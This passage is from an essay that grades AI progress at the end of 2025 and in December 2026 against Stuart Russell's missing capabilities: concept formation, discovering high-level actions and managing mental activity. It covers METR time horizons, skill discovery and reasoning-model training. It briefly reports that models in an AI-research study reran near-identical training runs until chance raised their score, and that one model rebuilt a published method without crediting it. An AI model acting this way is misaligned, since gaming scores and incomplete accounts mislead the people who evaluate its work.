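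Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains new concepts or combines known ones, which is what matters for Russell's question. Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that many mathematicians doubt the usefulness of proofs they can't follow. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that it isn't a proof at all, because a proof must be something people can share and gain insight from. Yates, a mathematician, thinks it may be his subject's "Move 37", the AlphaGo move against Lee Sedol that no expert expected and that turned out to be brilliant.

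Neither view answers the question about concepts. A new concept could be essential to a proof that no human ever understood, and Move 37 was a surprising move in a game whose concepts everyone knew. A better test, from Russell's backgammon example, is whether a new term makes the theory shorter. The proof's sixty thousand pages are little evidence that it fails this test, because Alpöge admitted that he had made it long as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary. The Lean code could eventually settle the matter, because every new definition has to appear in it explicitly. Someone would have to find the definitions that shorten the argument and check whether mathematicians already had them under another name.

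ARC Prize's organisers lean towards combination. In Faisal's account, they see 2026 as the year AI showed it could exhaustively work through open problems once someone had formalised them. Their next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test AI on tasks that need new ideas, which they call the invention gap.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found such a gap in AI research. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both also repeated nearly identical training runs until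 chance gave them a better score.

Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. These attempts show that knowledge now accumulates across models when people publish a discovery and developers train the next model on it. They also show that a model can know about a method without being able to make it work.

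This is a single task, and SDPO, a published success, is a demanding standard because most human researchers with the same budget would not have invented anything as good. The contrast with mathematics is still informative. Lean checks each step conclusively, so a model can try a huge number of combinations and keep what works. Training experiments are slow and their results are noisy, so a researcher has to choose carefully which ideas to try. That choice depends on overhypotheses, which Russell thought machines would need.

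### Grades

At the end of 2025, AI models had not achieved cumulative learning. They could name the relevant inputs for familiar problems, but they had learned this from reading, which counts under the previous item. The reasoning models that Vafa and colleagues tested did not apply a law they already knew when given unlabelled data, and Epoch AI found no sign that 2025 models learned from practice.

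As of December 2026, the grade is "partly met". The best models form simple new concepts in unfamiliar games, need no more experience there than people do, and have begun to improve over a week of practice. They have not matched what an ordinary person learns over years, which was the easier of Russell's two standards. The harder standard was the scientific community. AI has solved problems that defeated that community for more than a century, but it has not yet shown that it can supply the concepts that the next century of work would build on.

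## Discovering high-level actions and managing mental activity

Russell's last two items, discovering high-level actions and managing mental activity, are about what a machine does with its knowledge. He wrote on page 92 that a system with both abilities would be "a formidable decision maker in the real world". Progress on the two has been very different, so they need separate grades.

### Why plans need levels

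Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, with ten choices at each step. There are 10^1000 possible sequences, far too many for any computer to search. Suppose instead that the planner first chooses ten large steps, then breaks each into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten basic steps. The finished plan still has 1,000 basic steps, but the planner solves only 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 small problems with 10^10 sequences each. That is about 10^12 sequences in total, which a computer can search.

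This method is called hierarchical planning, and its large steps are called high-level actions. It saves work only if the parts can be planned more or less separately. A traveller who books the cheapest flight and then finds it lands after the last train has to go back and change the flight. If most steps interfered with each other like this, planning this way would save much less work.

In 2007 Russell, Bhaskara Marthi and Jason Wolfe proposed describing each high-level action by the set of situations it can lead to if the planner later fills in the details well. If a sequence of such actions can reach the goal, some detailed version of the plan must work, so the planner can commit to the sequence before knowing the details. By 2019 Russell thought researchers knew how to plan with a hierarchy of actions someone had given them, but lacked a method for building the hierarchy.

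Russell's test is whether a robot can discover standing up without any reward for standing. Training a robot to stand by rewarding it for raising its head off the ground is easy, but the trainer must already know what standing is. Russell wanted the robot to find out for itself that standing up is useful because it lets the robot walk, shake hands or see over a wall. He expected such a machine to then discover actions that have no name in any human language.

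### Using the actions people already have

People don't discover most of their high-level actions either. They learn them through language and culture, as Russell pointed out. Anyone can now plan to "buy a plane ticket", but in 1910 getting on a plane would have taken a long correspondence with aviation pioneers.

A language model learns the same library of actions from text. It also learns how to carry out each action, which a person had to specify for older planning programs. For example, it can list the steps of a visa application and break each one down further. An agent can then work through the steps and change the plan when something goes wrong.

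METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task agents can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

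| Model | Date of measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

These times describe how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. The parts of a long task have to be connected, as in debugging a complex system where each repair reveals another fault. The measure is therefore some evidence of whether an agent can follow a long plan.

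The later figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November using a new set with much longer tasks, although most of the human completion times in the set are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The original paper found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

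Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the early part of METR's trend, but the best models had passed that range by 2025, so it doesn't explain the growth since then.

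The most impressive long projects have been in mathematics. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic described how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had started a project on the same theorem in 2024 and planned to spend five years just reducing it to results already known in the 1980s.

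However, the agents were formalizing a proof that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had completed in the 1990s. The published work already divided the argument into theorems and lemmas, which are the high-level actions of mathematics. Filling in the details was a huge job, but the agents were mostly planning within a hierarchy that people had supplied.

Agents do worse on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. They were much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks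 from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such results discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that the real horizon at an 80 percent success rate is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap may come from the 80 percent threshold. If more than one task in five is impossible for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing password, the agent can't reach 80 percent even on very short tasks. But METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so we should expect some gap, and a work-week horizon on these tasks doesn't show that an agent can do a week of a researcher's work.

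### Finding new actions

Robots can learn some skills without being told what to do. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Archit Sharma and colleagues gave a four-legged robot no task and no demonstrations. It tried out numbered "skills", which at first meant nothing, and received a reward for making them predictable and different from each other:

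reward = ln [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ]

The robot starts in state s, uses skill z and ends up in state s′. The function q is the robot's learned prediction of where a skill will take it, and the average is over a random sample of skills. The reward is high when the result was easy to predict from the chosen skill but would have been unlikely under most others.

The robot learned to walk in different directions and with different gaits. A planner could then combine these skills to steer it to a destination, with no further training. This is close to what Russell wanted, since the robot found reusable actions and the planner treated each as a single step.

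But a distinctive skill can still be useless. A robot lying on its back could earn some reward by waving its legs in several recognisable ways. Standing up is useful because of what it makes possible next, but this formula rewards that only indirectly, if standing happens to allow more distinct movements. Russell had reason to know about this line of work, since Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues had used a similar method in 2018 to produce walking and jumping in simulated robots. In 2019 Russell still counted the discovery of actions as missing.

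Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for high-level actions inside a network of the same general kind as a language model (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). They trained it to predict the next movement of expert agents travelling between coloured locations, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The data did not label the experts' destinations, but the network still learned to represent each expert's current destination, because that information helps predict the next movement.

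The team then froze this network and added a second one to steer it. The second network changes the first one's internal activity, e, at a middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

Each setting of U makes the frozen network head for a particular place, and the second network learns from unlabelled data when to keep a setting and when to switch. Reinforcement learning can then choose among a few destinations instead of thousands of small movements. This method succeeded on new tasks with longer routes, where ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies one movement at a time, failed.

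The high-level actions were already present in the experts' behaviour, though, and the network learned where one ended and the next began. Russell's robot has to discover actions such as standing up without any demonstrations.

The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, for which GPT-6 Astra made up its own planning shorthand, come closer to Russell's test in one way. The player has to work out unexplained controls, which is a little like having motors and not knowing what they do. The games are small, and a level ends when the player wins, so the model eventually learns what success is. Still, no text could have given it a ready-made list of actions for these games.

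### The grade for discovering actions

At the end of 2025 the grade is "not met". Agents were already good at using actions that people had named, but Russell wanted them to discover new ones, and the evidence for that came from a few walking skills and a small simulation.

As of December 2026 the grade is barely "partly met", based on the unfamiliar games. Someone who required a physical robot would still say "not met". None of the evidence so far includes a useful large-scale action that people had never thought of, the kind that would let machines plan in ways people can't.

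### When a thought is worth having

A planner can't consider everything, even with good high-level actions. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Russell and Wefald treated each piece of thinking as an action with a cost and a benefit:

value of a computation = expected value of the best choice after it − value of the current best choice − cost

Suppose option A is worth 0.60, and option B is worth 0.75 with probability 0.25 and 0.48 otherwise. B is worth 0.5475 on average, so A is the better choice for now. Finding out B's true value means giving up 0.01. A quarter of the time, B will turn out to be worth 0.75 and the decision will change to B; otherwise it will stay with A. The expected value after thinking is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.6375, a gain of 0.0375 over choosing A immediately. Subtracting the 0.01 leaves a net gain of 0.0275, so the computation is worth doing.

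The gain comes entirely from the chance of changing the decision. If B could never be worth more than 0.60, computing its exact value would be wasted effort, however uncertain that value was. Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so a system needs a quick estimate. An estimate that looks only one step ahead can undervalue a long calculation, because the first step rarely changes a decision by itself.

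AlphaGo could manage its computation fairly simply because every unit of computation did the same thing, adding a position to a tree of possible moves and evaluating it. Russell guessed that Lee Sedol used at most a few thousand units per move, against AlphaGo's millions or billions, but that Lee had more ways to think. Lee could divide the board into separate fights, set a goal such as keeping a group alive, or rule out a whole class of moves. Russell wrote that nobody knew how to organise such varied thinking in a machine.

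### How reasoning models learned to check their work

Language models could already write out any kind of thinking that people describe in words, and reinforcement learning taught them when to use each kind.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the clearest public account of how this works. The company took a pretrained model and had it attempt each maths problem many times. A simple program checked the final answers, and each attempt got a score relative to the others:

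score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If four of sixteen attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every word of the right attempts a little more likely and every word of the wrong ones a little less likely. Attempts in which the model checked its work or went back after a mistake were more often right, so these habits became more common, although nobody had told the model to do either. On a difficult American maths competition, accuracy rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent, and the model's answers grew from hundreds of words to thousands.

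Zichen Liu and colleagues qualified this account in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They found that DeepSeek's base model sometimes stopped to reconsider even before reinforcement learning, so training had strengthened an existing behavior. They also found that the training method spread the penalty for a wrong answer across all its words, so a long wrong answer was penalized less per word than a short one. Some of the growth in answer length came from this weaker penalty rather than from useful reasoning.

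The reward also left out cost, the last term in Russell and Wefald's formula. Xingyu Chen and colleagues showed the effect of this omission in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024). Asked to add two and three, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solved the problem 13 times in one answer. Across several sets of maths problems, the first solution was right more than 90 percent of the time. When the team trained the model to prefer its shorter correct answers, its output on one standard set became 48.6 percent shorter, with about the same accuracy. Some of the same researchers later found that, on hard problems, such models had the opposite fault and kept dropping promising approaches too early.

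Developers have since tried to make models think only as long as a task requires. In January 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with a bonus for correct answers that were short compared with its other attempts. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming, used 93.7 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the tenth of requests that needed the least work, and spent about twice as long on the tenth that needed the most. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, decides whether to think at length before answering, while the user chooses a general level of effort. That level in effect sets how much benefit would justify more thinking, and the model estimates whether the benefit would be that large.

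### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, is the best test of how well a model makes such choices. It uses eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions from the results. The coding agent is the same for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 used the computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts.

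Like a computation in Russell and Wefald's formula, an experiment uses resources and is useful if its result might change what the researcher concludes or does next. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held throughout, the best model at the end of 2025 was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

However, TasteVal counts the computing power that experiments use, but not what the model uses to think. A model could do well by thinking for a long time about which small experiment to run. That may be sensible when experiments need a lot of computing power, but a good score doesn't show that the model manages its thinking efficiently. Other models have also managed experiments badly this year, as the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's study showed.

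Models are weaker still at deciding what is worth working on. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, according to Faisal, a year after rating every model "clearly below the bar."

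How models are trained to manage their thinking helps explain this weakness. Training reinforces the thoughts that lead to a reward. In mathematics, a program can supply that reward within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

### The grade for managing mental activity

The grade for the end of 2025 is "partly met". Reasoning models could switch between many kinds of thinking and spend more effort on harder problems, though mainly in fields where a program could check the answer.

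As of December 2026 the grade is still "partly met", despite much progress. The best model is now better at choosing AI experiments than the best experts tested. But Russell's standard covers every kind of decision, and models are still poor at choosing what to focus on when answers can't be checked quickly.
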